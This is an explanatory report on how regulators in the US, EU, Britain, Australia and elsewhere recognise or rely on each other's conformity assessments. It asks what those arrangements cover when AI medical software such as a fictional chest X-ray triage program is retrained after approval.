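# Mutual recognition of conformity assessments for continuously updated AI systems

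## What conformity assessment and reliance are, and how AI products change after approval

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product, process or organisation meets set requirements. For a heart monitor, it can include a laboratory measuring how much current leaks from the device, an inspector visiting the factory, and an official reading the maker's file and deciding whether the monitor may go on sale. Governments require some form of conformity assessment for medical devices, medicines, cars and aircraft, and a maker who sells in ten countries could in principle face ten assessments of one product.

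To avoid that repetition, governments accept parts of one another's work. Some sign mutual recognition agreements, treaties under which each side accepts the assessments that the other side's designated bodies carry out. Others practice reliance, in which a regulator gives weight to a foreign regulator's assessment but makes its own decision and remains responsible for it. The regulator whose assessment the others use is called the reference regulator.

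Treaties and reliance both rest on the assumption that the product sold abroad is essentially the one assessed at home, a condition regulators call sameness. A steel hip implant easily meets this condition, but machine-learning software may not, because its maker can retrain it on new data and send the new version overnight to every hospital that uses it.

### Who assesses, and what they assess

*Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, takes its definition of conformity assessment from the international standards. Under that definition, almost anything can be assessed, including a product, service, design, data set, claim, person or company.

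For many low-risk goods, European law lets the maker assess its own product by checking it against the requirements and signing a declaration. A notified body, which is an organisation (often a private company) designated by an EU state, assesses higher-risk products against EU law. Approved bodies do the same job in Great Britain under British law. In the United States, a public regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviews medical devices itself.

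The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act relied on internal checks by the makers of many high-risk systems. In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) called for stronger institutional safeguards around these checks. Outside assessors need checking too, so national accreditation bodies examine whether a laboratory, inspector or certifier is competent for its task.

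When a product keeps changing, it matters what the assessor examined. Someone who assesses a product version runs or reviews tests on one build of the software. The resulting measurements, such as the share of collapsed lungs that build 1.0 finds in 2,000 test images, apply to that build. Someone who audits a quality management system examines the maker's procedures for designing and testing the software, approving releases and handling complaints from hospitals. The audit finding still holds after the model is retrained, but it does not include an accuracy figure for any build. An assessment of an organisation is broader and covers its staff, equipment and independence, as when an accreditation body examines a laboratory.

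Mökander and colleagues regard audits of organisations and audits of technical systems as complements, because some legal duties concern a company's conduct and others concern the properties of its products. That seems right, since a model can turn out good or bad however careful the company is.

### Degrees of acceptance

Acceptance across borders comes in degrees, which differ in how much of the judgement the receiving regulator hands over.

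The most limited form of reliance is accepting a test report. The regulator trusts another laboratory's measurements instead of repeating the tests, but draws its own conclusions from them. The FDA does this with results from accredited laboratories under its Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment. CEN-CENELEC describes a network of reciprocal agreements among accreditation bodies, which gives a regulator in one country some reason to trust a laboratory in another.

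Accepting an audit goes further. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one audit of a maker's quality management system serves several regulators that might otherwise each send their own inspectors. The programme had 15 auditing organisations at the end of US fiscal year 2025, according to *FDA publishes CDRH international harmonization annual assessment fiscal year 2025*, a summary by the consultancy Emergo by UL.

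In reliance on an approval, the receiving regulator uses the reference regulator's whole decision but still issues its own, and may ask for more evidence, attach conditions or refuse. Regulators in many countries use US decisions this way. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, observes that FDA clearance often works as a gateway to use around the world, and worries about poorer countries that adopt tools without validating them locally. The FDA's device centre now also has a reliance portal, listed under 14 September in *CDRH New* (2026), the centre's running log of announcements.

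Automatic recognition removes the second country's approval decision. When a notified body in Ireland certifies a device, the maker can sell it in Poland without Polish approval, though Polish authorities can still act against it if it proves dangerous.

A mutual recognition agreement may cover test reports, audits or finished certificates, so its place on this scale depends on what the parties signed.

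The more of the assessment a regulator leaves to others, the less it tends to know about the product. A regulator that accepted only test reports has the results on file and can compare a new version with them, but one that recognised a certificate automatically may have no technical file to compare an update with.

### How an AI product changes after approval

Approved products have always changed. The maker of a device approved through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route, must file a supplement for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. Carvalho (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, counts 53,315 supplements for 1,678 such devices up to the end of 2024, or about 32 per device.

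A machine-learning product may need to change even if nobody has damaged or misused it. Hospitals buy new scanners, patient populations shift, diseases take new forms, and slight differences in input can make a deep-learning model perform worse. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, argue that makers therefore have to update such models regularly to keep them safe and effective.

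The table shows the main kinds of change, with examples from a program that looks for urgent findings on chest X-rays.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Retraining on newer data | The maker fits the model again with last year's images added |
| Fine-tuning for one hospital | The maker trains the model further on images from a hospital whose portable machines give grainy pictures |
| Moved alert threshold | The program raises an alert at a score of 0.4 instead of 0.5 |
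| New input device | The program starts to accept images from a brand of scanner that it used to reject |
| New patient group | The maker extends the program from adults to children |
| Changed prompt or tool | The maker rewrites the standing instructions to a language model that drafts the alert, or lets it look up earlier scans |
| Swapped underlying model | The maker replaces the general model beneath the product with a newer one |

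The size of a change is a poor guide to the size of its effect. Moving a threshold alters one number without changing the model, yet it determines how many sick patients the program misses and how many false alarms a radiologist has to review. Retraining can replace millions of numbers and change almost nothing that a doctor would notice. It can also do harm that does not show up in an average. González and colleagues warn of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that trains further on new cases loses part of what it learned from the old ones, and note that a new version may be better for some groups of patients and worse for others. A regulator whose population differs from that of the reference country has good reason to ask which groups. Legal tests that vary by country determine which of these changes create a new product in law.

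Carvalho distinguishes global changes, which are the same for every user, from local changes, which vary with the characteristics of the site. Fine-tuning a model for one hospital is a local change. If a manufacturer does this separately for forty hospitals, it has forty models on the market under one name, and strictly speaking, an assessment of the original covers none of them.

Prompt changes and model swaps mostly concern products built on large general-purpose models, with which device regulators have little experience. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI as of September 2026. The FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on such devices in August. In September, however, DeepHealth received clearance for a chest X-ray program built on a foundation model, which is a model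 that one developer trains on broad data and others adapt to particular tasks (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). Companies with such products must decide whether to switch each time a better foundation model comes out.

Products also differ in how they change. Some use a "locked" model, which stays fixed until the maker releases a new version, so each version can have a number, a date and a test result. Others use a model that keeps learning in use. It adjusts to the cases it processes, so it changes from one day to the next without anyone approving the change.

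Most authorised devices use models that change in releases, which Carvalho attributes to traditional rules. Those rules required a maker either to lock the device on approval or to file again after a modification, and a model that alters itself soon no longer matches the version the regulator tested. Even releases with new training data seem rare. González and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which makers of only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices reported an update with new data. The true share may be higher, since that figure depends on what makers disclosed. It also predates the FDA's final guidance on change plans, which let a maker carry out updates that the regulator approved in advance.

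González and colleagues attribute the rarity largely to the cost and slowness of re-approval. Makers in Europe also faced a queue. In July 2023, only seven of 35 notified bodies on one tracker offered an audit within a year. Some makers could not retrain from scratch because privacy rules blocked access to part of the original data.

### A chest X-ray program in three countries

The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. The software vendor IntuitionLabs counted 1,614 entries after the update of 4 September 2026, the latest of them for a decision of 29 June. Mesko gives the same total, up from 1,451 a year earlier.

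The total is an imprecise count of AI products. On its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page, the FDA says that it finds entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, and that the list is not comprehensive. Each entry is a decision, so one product can appear more than once. Galileo CDS's GBrain MRI, for example, has entries for April and August 2025 under separate submission numbers. The list also leaves out much of the AI used in health care, because the FDA regulates only a subset of it as medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

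Most of the devices are in radiology. The FDA authorised a record 331 devices in 2025, according to MedTech Dive, and at least 255 of that year's clearances were for radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. IntuitionLabs counts 1,553 of the 1,614 entries as coming through the 510(k) route, which requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the US market. So the typical authorised AI device is an imaging program that the FDA cleared by comparison with an earlier device. These clearances seldom come with evidence that patients fare better. Lunde linked only three of 1,357 cleared AI devices to studies of outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

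Suppose a fictional program of this typical kind checks each chest X-ray for signs of a collapsed lung and, when its score passes a threshold, moves the image to the top of the radiologist's queue. The radiologist still reads every image. US regulations class such products as radiological computer-aided triage and notification software, a category that appears in AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. The FDA cleared version 1 through the 510(k) route, so version 1 is the baseline for comparing later versions. The maker then began to supply the program in Australia and Great Britain, relying on the US clearance to enter both markets. (The example assumes entry to both; real conditions differ between them.) Every three months the maker retrains the model and sends the new version to customers in all three countries. Judging by the 2% figure, few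 real makers update their products that often.

Supply on these terms depends on the United States continuing to assess such software, which has been in dispute. A petition of October 2025 asked the FDA to exempt several kinds of radiology AI, including triage programs, from 510(k) review under certain conditions. The agency refused in a letter of 1 April 2026, for reasons including variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*). Had the FDA agreed, some new triage programs would have reached the market with no US clearance for anyone abroad to rely on. A Federal Register notice on exempting this software appeared on 16 September, according to the FDA's log. The agency was still clearing triage programs in November, including one for nine findings on abdominal and pelvic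 CT scans (Hall, 2026, *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*).

A year after clearance, the fictional maker has retrained its model four times, and hospitals in Sydney and Leeds are running version 5. The FDA assessed only version 1, so it is unclear what Australia and Great Britain accepted when they relied on its assessment.

If the two countries accepted only version 1, their hospitals have been using an unassessed product since the first retraining. If they accepted the maker's way of working, version 5 is acceptable as long as the maker followed its procedures, but a 510(k) review mainly examines the product, and both countries may know little about those procedures. If they accepted the FDA's judgement, including its future judgements, they have left decisions about updates to the FDA, which may never have reviewed those updates either.

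## How regulators accept each other's assessments of devices and medicines

Australia and Britain may have accepted one version of the chest X-ray program, the maker's way of working, or the FDA's judgement. Which of these they accepted depends partly on whether they acted under a mutual recognition agreement or by reliance. A mutual recognition agreement binds a government to accept certain results, while reliance lets it decide how far to trust them.

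### A mutual recognition agreement, step by step

In 1998 the European Community and the United States signed an agreement that covered medical devices, medicine factories, telecommunications equipment, recreational boats and some electrical goods. Its text, *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement*, is a good guide to the usual stages of mutual recognition.

Officials begin by comparing the two legal systems. In 1998 each side kept its own rules, so a German body that assessed a device for the American market would have applied American requirements. The comparison was about whether a foreign body's check would give as much assurance as a domestic one. For inspections of medicine factories, the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) similarly defines two systems as equivalent if they are comparable enough for a foreign inspection report to give adequate information about compliance, even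 where procedures differ.

Under their mutual recognition agreement, the EU and Switzerland treat their technical rules as equivalent in every covered sector except hot-water boilers and prepackaged goods, according to *MRA Switzerland*, a guide by the Swiss economic affairs secretariat (SECO). In the sectors with equivalent rules, a single assessment under either set is enough for both markets.

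Each government then designates assessment bodies and proposes them to the other in writing. Under the 1998 text, the other side has 60 days to confirm or oppose each body. If it contests a body's competence with documented evidence, the body stays off the list, and a joint committee of the two governments may order a check.

Before either side has to accept the other's results, the two go through a confidence-building period in which they study each other's assessors, often by auditing factories together. After that, each side must accept the work of the listed bodies, and the authorities that designated those bodies must keep auditing them.

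Both sides keep strong safeguards. A regulator can still recall or ban any product that it finds may be dangerous or break its rules, as long as it informs the other side within 15 days and gives reasons. A government that doubts an assessment body can also have it suspended. The government sends its reasons in writing, and the body may reply. If two committees each fail to settle the matter within 10 days, the suspension takes effect at that government's request. Results that the body issued earlier normally remain valid. Either government can suspend its obligations for a whole sector in certain cases, such as when a breach by the other side keeps its products out of the other market, and either can leave the agreement on six months' notice.

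Another clause prevents recognition from extending automatically to third countries. For example, the United States need not accept a country's results just because the EU has a separate agreement with that country.

The text also requires each government to give 60 days' notice of a relevant change in its law and prompt notice of changes to its assessment bodies. The general articles don't require notice when a product changes after assessment, which is understandable because most goods in 1998 didn't change after they left the factory. Under such an agreement, version 5 of the X-ray program could be imported on the basis of version 1's results, and the importing government would learn of the update only if a sector annex or its own law required someone to report it.

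### The 1998 agreement in practice

The device part of the agreement took effect on 7 December 1998 with a three-year transition. According to FDA's *The US/EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2002), a progress report prepared jointly with the European Commission, European bodies would inspect makers' quality systems for all classes of device and carry out 510(k) evaluations for selected low-to-medium-risk devices. American bodies would do the equivalent work under European law.

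In December 2001, when the transition was due to end, neither side was ready to list any assessment bodies. The joint committee extended the transition by 24 months. Over the following year, the FDA carried out six joint audits with European assessors, and one European body, SGS Yarsley, made two inspections by itself. The FDA also confirmed that SGS Yarsley and a German body, TÜV Product Service, met its criteria. This was slow progress, because the annex could start only once each side had a substantial number of listed bodies.

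Some of the resistance came from inside the FDA. Dickinson, a trade journalist, reported in 1998 that the agency's compliance and enforcement officers disliked the agreement and that many would probably resign unless the agency met their concerns.

The annex seems to have changed little. ECIPE's *Addressing the Regulatory Divergences in the Medical Devices Sector* called earlier attempts on devices "basically" fruitless and found that manufacturers still repeated clinical tests. The Brussels think tank wrote it with a proposed transatlantic trade treaty in mind. The 2025 US-EU trade deal also left out medical technology (McCarty, 2025, *Medtech Europe wary of US, EU trade deal's exclusion of devices*). Britain's device regulator, the MHRA, has since announced that it and the FDA are exploring ways to recognise parts of each other's approvals.

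Mutual recognition for medicines had a similar start but worked out better. The 1998 annex on inspections of medicine factories never fully came into use, according to the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). Negotiators rewrote it in 2017. That June, the EU confirmed that the FDA could inspect to an equivalent standard, and on 1 November the FDA confirmed the first eight European inspectorates. According to EMA's *EU-US mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase*, the FDA had never before recognised another country's inspectorate. The FDA then confirmed the remaining member states. Slovakia was the last, on 11 July 2019, about 21 years after the original agreement was signed.

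Since that date, importers have not had to retest batches of most American medicines for human use on arrival in Europe, if the controls took place in the United States. The FDA finished the same exercise for veterinary medicines on 29 May 2026. Since October 2025, EU authorities have also been able to use FDA inspections of factories in other countries, after a case-by-case assessment, and postpone their own. Vaccines and plasma-derived medicines remain outside the operational scope. Both sides may still inspect each other's factories in exceptional cases.

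Two differences may explain why mutual recognition succeeded for inspections but stalled for devices. In 2017 the FDA was judging public inspectorates, while the device annex required it to trust private firms. The medicines agreement is also narrower, covering only whether a factory follows good manufacturing practice and leaving each side to decide whether to approve the medicine. EMA's *Mutual recognition agreements (MRA)* lists other such agreements with Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and Switzerland, the oldest in operation since 1999.

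### Switzerland's device chapter

The Swiss agreement shows how recognition can lapse even when the products stay the same. It covers 20 sectors that account for 76% of Swiss industrial exports to the EU, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). The agreement lists the laws that each side treats as equivalent, so the two governments must update the list whenever one of them replaces a law.

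A new EU regulation on medical devices began to apply on 26 May 2021. Switzerland had adopted corresponding rules, but the EU declined to update the device chapter because the two sides had not agreed on wider institutional questions, such as how Switzerland should follow future EU law and who should settle disputes. Chambers' *Mutual recognition of medical devices between the EU and Switzerland* (2026) explains that from 26 May 2021 Swiss makers had to meet the same obligations as makers from any other non-member country. A Swiss company now needs an assessment by a body in the EU and an authorised representative there.

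Switzerland also dropped out of the joint EU system for monitoring devices on the market, and the Federal Council concedes that Swiss authorities now find it harder to get the information they need to act quickly on unsafe products. A country can import devices without a mutual recognition agreement, but it may learn about their faults later than it would with one.

The proposed fix would require the parties to add new EU laws to the agreement as they appear, with an arbitration procedure for disputes. The European Parliament approved the package on 25 November 2026 by 584 votes to 13 (Le News, *European Parliament approves new deal with Switzerland*, 2026). The upper house of the Swiss parliament has approved it with amendments, but the lower house has yet to vote. A referendum is very likely, and all 27 EU states must still approve the result.

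OFCOM's *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025), a report by the Swiss communications office, found that the EU's AI Act affects 12 of the 20 sectors in the Swiss-EU mutual recognition agreement when products contain AI components. The agreement does not cover the Act's requirements, so a manufacturer whose Swiss certificate for a machine is still accepted in the EU would need a second assessment in the EU for the AI inside it.

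### Reliance, step by step

A regulator can rely on another regulator's assessments without a treaty. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026) describes how to build a reliance programme.

The regulator starts by choosing one or more reference regulators. The playbook advises it to evaluate their competence and laws before choosing. Under the playbook, a reference can also be a conformity assessment body or the World Health Organization's product-vetting programme.

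The manufacturer then submits the reference regulator's approval with supporting documents. Singapore's Health Sciences Authority asks for proof of approval and a summary of the technical file. Brazil's regulator, ANVISA, asks for a declaration of eligibility and an approval document that identifies the device, its manufacturer, intended use and authorised instructions for use.

The relying regulator focuses on issues the foreign review could not settle, such as requirements specific to its own market. Singapore and Brazil can each ask for more data, and each makes its own final decision. The playbook calls this an abridged pathway. It uses "recognition" for cases where a regulator accepts the foreign decision with little or no review, even without a treaty.

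WHO set out how regulators should behave in such arrangements in WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021). IMDRF (2024) lists its six principles:

- Universality means that reliance is for every regulator, including large and well-funded ones.
- Sovereignty means that each regulator decides whether to rely, on whom and how far.
- Transparency means that a regulator publishes its reasons and methods for relying.
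- Respect for the legal basis means that reliance must fit national and regional law.
- Consistency means that a regulator treats similar products and applicants alike.
- Competency means that the relying regulator has enough expertise to judge what it receives.

A regulator that relies on another's assessment still needs people who can read a validation study, because otherwise it cannot tell whether the study applies to its own population. WHO advises regulators to spend the time they save through reliance on work that nobody abroad can do for them, including safety monitoring, market surveillance and oversight of local manufacturing and distribution.

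### Why sameness is a condition

When one regulator relies on another's assessment, it has evidence only about the product the other regulator examined. Jordan's regulator, the JFDA, therefore requires the supplied product to have the same essential characteristics as the examined one, and Brazil requires a device to be "essentially identical" to the approved one. For a medicine, officials can compare ingredients, strength and place of manufacture.

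Software is harder to compare on paper. Brazil requires an approval document with particulars including the product's name, intended use, manufacturer and instructions. These are the same for versions 1 and 5 of the X-ray program, though four rounds of retraining may have changed every number in the model. Singapore asks that the product have no essential differences in intended use from the approved version, and version 5 would meet that condition too. A regulator would need a version number or a fingerprint of the model file to notice the difference, and a new test result to know whether it mattered.

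If regulators read sameness strictly and counted each retrained version as a different product, the maker would have to return to the reference regulator every three months or stop updating abroad. Hospitals in relying countries might then run an older and possibly worse model than American hospitals. Regulators therefore need to decide how much a model can change and still count as the same product, but nobody has yet settled which characteristics of a model are essential.

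### One audit for several regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program avoids having to establish that products are the same by assessing the manufacturer. Its full members are the device regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States, according to *Conformity Assessment Procedures for Medical Devices* (2025), a consultation by Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration. An auditing organisation, typically a private certification company, carries out a single audit against all five regulators' requirements.

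The regulators share supervision of the auditors. According to IMDRF, they decide together which organisations to admit and reassess each one every year. A new organisation first receives authorisation from one participating regulator and becomes "recognised" after passing that regulator's assessment. Other countries can join as affiliates, which use the audit reports to varying degrees without taking part in the supervision.

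Auditors return to the maker of the X-ray program every year. They can ask to see how the company tested versions 2 to 5 and who approved each release. The audit is one of the few times an outsider might look at those records. But auditors work from samples, and they check whether the company followed its procedure. If that procedure sets a weak test, the company can follow it and still release a worse model.

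### Australia's comparable overseas regulators

Australia goes further than most wealthy countries in using foreign product assessments. Its law lists the overseas regulators and assessment bodies whose documents the Therapeutic Goods Administration accepts, including the US FDA, Singapore's regulator and the EU's notified bodies. According to the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, Australia decides which bodies to list by considering how comparable their legal frameworks are to its own, their expertise, their monitoring of products after sale and their record of cooperation.

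The TGA's *Use of market authorisation evidence from comparable overseas regulators and assessment bodies* sets out two ways an applicant can use this evidence. The evidence can support a shortened TGA assessment that ends in an Australian certificate, or accompany an application to enter the device directly in the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods. The TGA may still audit an application, and every device must meet Australian safety and performance requirements regardless of the foreign evidence.

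British notified bodies fell off the list when Britain's transition out of the EU ended on 31 December 2020, because they became "approved bodies", a category that Australian law did not mention. The TGA stopped accepting their new documents, although it regarded British rules as largely comparable with its own. It restored acceptance from 1 December 2025 because it feared that patients might lose access to devices, according to its *Therapeutic Goods (Medical Devices—Information that Must Accompany Application for Inclusion) Amendment Determination* (2025). Britain has a new reliance route of its own.

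That instrument also ties acceptance to the British regulations as they stood on 1 December 2025, so later British amendments have no effect in Australia until Australia adopts them. Such a dated baseline is harder to find for the software that enters Australia under those regulations. Switzerland's package, by contrast, follows EU law as it changes.

Suppose Australia puts the X-ray program in Class IIa, one of the lower-to-middle risk classes. The maker can apply with a single-audit certificate and the FDA's clearance. A year later, the certificate still covers the company, but the clearance is for a model the company no longer ships. Australia has a separate rule on updates made under foreign change plans, but this maker has no such plan because the FDA cleared only version 1.

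### The AI Act's route for foreign assessors

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act (current text on the European Commission's *Article 39* page) allows a body established in a non-member country to do the work of a notified body if the Union has concluded an agreement with that country. The body must also meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies, such as independence and competence, or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The European Commission's *Recital 127* links this idea to world trade rules and calls on the Commission to actively pursue mutual recognition agreements.

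No agreement under Article 39 appears to exist as of early December 2026. Such an agreement would resemble the EU's 1998 agreement with the United States, in that a Canadian or Japanese body would check products against European law rather than its own country's AI rules.

Its reach would also be limited. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) sets out which systems need an outside assessor. Makers of high-risk systems for education, employment or law enforcement do their own assessments, so they don't need a notified body at home or abroad. Some biometric systems and regulated products such as medical devices may need an outside assessor. For products, the assessment under existing product law also covers the Act's requirements. An American body authorised only under Article 39 could presumably not certify the X-ray program for Europe, because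 it would lack authority under device law.

### Accreditation and the AI management standard

The accreditation bodies that check assessors also recognize one another's work, below the level of governments. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, write that each EU state has only one such body, a public, non-profit authority. Before a body joins a reciprocal agreement, a team from several countries watches it at work and reports to the group. Bodies that pass sign an arrangement and treat results from one another's accredited laboratories and certifiers as equivalent to results from their own.

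The 1998 agreement left private arrangements among assessment bodies in place, but these arrangements do not bind regulators. A health ministry may ignore a foreign certificate even if every accreditation body would accept it.

Companies that sell AI increasingly show certificates of conformity with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. The standard requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, control its data and suppliers, monitor its systems and correct faults. A certifier reads the organisation's documents, interviews staff and checks whether practice matches the documents. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. How much it counts abroad depends on whether an accreditation body has approved the certifier for this standard, since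 certifiers can issue certificates without accreditation.

The certificate names an organisation and the activities the audit covered, but it contains no measurement of any model. The standard sets no minimum accuracy, and the company largely chooses its own objectives, so two certified companies can sell X-ray programs of very different quality. An Australian official could infer from the certificate that the maker has some process for evaluating new versions, but could not learn how many collapsed lungs version 5 misses, whether it does worse on elderly patients than version 1, or which version a hospital in Sydney is running. The certificate also does not replace a device-quality audit like the one in the single audit programme, which tests a maker against medical device law.

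Like the results of other company audits, the certificate remains valid after an AI system is retrained. Regulators could make more use of it if they combined it with test results for each version of the system.

### The case for recognition and reliance

In its rule implementing the 1998 agreement, the FDA expected less duplicate inspection abroad, faster approvals and wider surveillance (FDA, 1998). The medicines agreement has delivered part of this. European inspectors no longer routinely repeat FDA inspections, and importers skip the second batch test. EMA adds that inspectors can turn to riskier sites, which is plausible but harder to verify.

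The clearest figure on the speed of reliance comes from poorer countries. 41 regulators have signed up to a WHO procedure that shares assessments of diagnostic tests with national regulators. According to WHO, 38 products were registered under the procedure in an average of 71 days. Reliance can therefore be quick, but the time saved is unknown because there is no matching average for the ordinary route in the same countries.

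The shortage of assessors may be the strongest argument for mutual recognition of AI assessments. Few people can judge a radiology model well, and in Europe demand for notified bodies exceeds supply, which has led to queues. If ten countries each assess the X-ray program, ten teams work on much the same question. The countries could instead share one thorough assessment and use the other teams to find out how the program performs in their own hospitals.

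### The case against

The accountability objection is that a regulator can properly answer only for what it has examined. Under WHO's definition of reliance, a regulator that uses another's assessment remains responsible for its own decision, even though it may have seen only a summary of that assessment. The assessor may also depend on the maker for income. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies under contract with the companies they assess. Recognition extends that weakness to every country that accepts the assessment.

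Mutual recognition can also spread errors. In 2010, French inspectors found that Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants, had filled many of its products with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system, and the implants had reached women across Europe and elsewhere. Because the company hid the switch, ten separate approvals might also have missed it. But the case shows how a certificate can stay in force, and keep markets open, after a product no longer matches its approved file. A company that retrains an AI model every three months would create the same mismatch without any fraud.

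The remaining worry is that makers will pick whichever regulator requires the least. Good data on how often they do so are hard to find, but they have the opportunity. A European maker can approach notified bodies in any EU state, and an applicant in Australia can choose among several kinds of foreign evidence. Choosing reference regulators carefully limits the harm, although a regulator that was strict when Australia listed it may relax its standards later.

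Some Class IIa devices are exempt from 510(k) review in the United States, so the FDA issues no product assessment for them. Under an Australian rule in force since December 2025, the TGA accepts a single-audit certificate for these devices, along with a statement that identifies the device and its exempt status. The rule makes sense for simple, well-understood products. But if the FDA exempted triage software, as proposed in the 2025 petition, and Australia classed the X-ray program as IIa, the program could enter Australia without a product review by either regulator, unless the TGA chose to audit the application.

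## When an update counts as a new product

When the maker of the fictional X-ray program finishes retraining version 2, it has to decide whether the FDA's clearance of version 1 still covers the update. If version 2 is legally a new product, the maker must file again and wait for clearance. Otherwise, it can release version 2 the same day in Boston, Sydney and Leeds.

Each jurisdiction has its own test for when an update counts as a new product, and the maker is usually the first to apply it. A regulator may see the maker's reasoning only at an inspection or after something has gone wrong, and a regulator abroad may never see it.

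### The American rule

Section 807.81 of the US device regulations requires the maker of a cleared device to file a new 510(k) submission for a major change in intended use or for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", such as a significant change in design, material or manufacturing process. Because of the word "could", the maker has to file even if no one knows yet whether the change did harm. A change that greatly improves the device can also require a submission.

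The FDA explained "significantly" for software in guidance from 2017, which leads the maker through a series of questions. An update that only strengthens cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device, needs no submission. Neither does one that only brings the device back to the specification the FDA cleared. Any other update probably needs one in any of these cases:

- It creates or alters a risk of significant harm that the cleared version does not already control.
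- It calls for a new or altered safeguard against such harm.
- It could significantly affect clinical functions or performance directly tied to the intended use.

If none of these applies, the maker writes down its reasons, keeps them on file and releases the update.

The question about performance will usually decide the case for a retrained model, since makers retrain to change performance. The guidance sets no numerical threshold, so a company whose new version finds 93% of collapsed lungs instead of 94% has to judge for itself whether the one-point drop is significant. It can avoid that judgement if the FDA has already approved a change plan that covers the update.

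### European device and product law

Under the EU's medical device regulation, a maker must tell its notified body about substantial changes to its quality system or its range of devices. For the riskiest devices, the notified body must also approve any design change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use.

The most detailed European list of software changes is in MDCG 2020-3, guidance from a group of national device authorities on devices certified under the previous directives. Makers may keep selling these devices for a transitional period, provided they make no significant change to the design or intended purpose. MDCG 2020-3 explains "significant change" with flowcharts and examples. Under its software chart, a major change of operating system, a changed algorithm, a modified architecture or database structure, and a new diagnostic feature are all significant.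 Security patches and corrections of errors that pose no safety risk are not significant.

A maker can apply such a list before running any tests, so it takes less work to use than the American questions. But "changed algorithm" is ambiguous for a neural network. Every retraining is significant if the phrase covers any new set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but none is if it covers only a new model design.

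For products in general, the European Commission's Blue Guide of 2022, a non-binding notice on EU product rules, gives three criteria. As Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, an issue paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports them, a modified product is new if:

- the modification changes its original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee;
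- the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased; and
- someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

The Blue Guide treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. Even when an update makes a product new, the maker need not repeat tests on aspects the update did not affect. For example, if an update changed only the accuracy of an X-ray program, the maker would have to redo the accuracy tests but not its work on the user manual.

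The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products, exempts medical devices but comes with the most developed EU guidance on software updates. Under Article 3(30), a change after marketing is a substantial modification if it affects compliance with the essential cybersecurity requirements or modifies the intended purpose for which the product was assessed. According to Schnurr, the Commission's draft guidance added that an update is substantial if it brings new or increased risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate, for instance by opening a new route for attackers or making a known attack more likely.

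The European Commission published its final guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026, with 67 practical examples, according to its *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The guidance is not binding, and the Act's main duties start on 11 December 2027. Industry welcomed the changes from the draft, which lower the risk that routine security fixes bring disproportionate compliance work, according to the Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026).

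### The AI Act's test and its new dates

Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change, after marketing, that the provider (the Act's term for the maker) did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy, or modify the intended purpose for which the system was assessed.

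Article 43(4) has an exception for systems that continue to learn after marketing. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes this learning as automatic adaptation. The exception may not apply to the X-ray program, because the program does not adapt by itself. Its maker retrains it and releases a new version. In that case, the maker would have to argue that it foresaw the quarterly retraining, which under Article 3(23) is also enough to keep the retraining from counting as a substantial modification.

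Article 3(23) covers changes that affect compliance, while recital 128 includes any that *may* affect it, such as a change of operating system or software architecture. A recital cannot override an article, but a cautious provider might follow the wider wording and reassess more often.

None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules because standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and education. They apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, for AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I, including medical devices.

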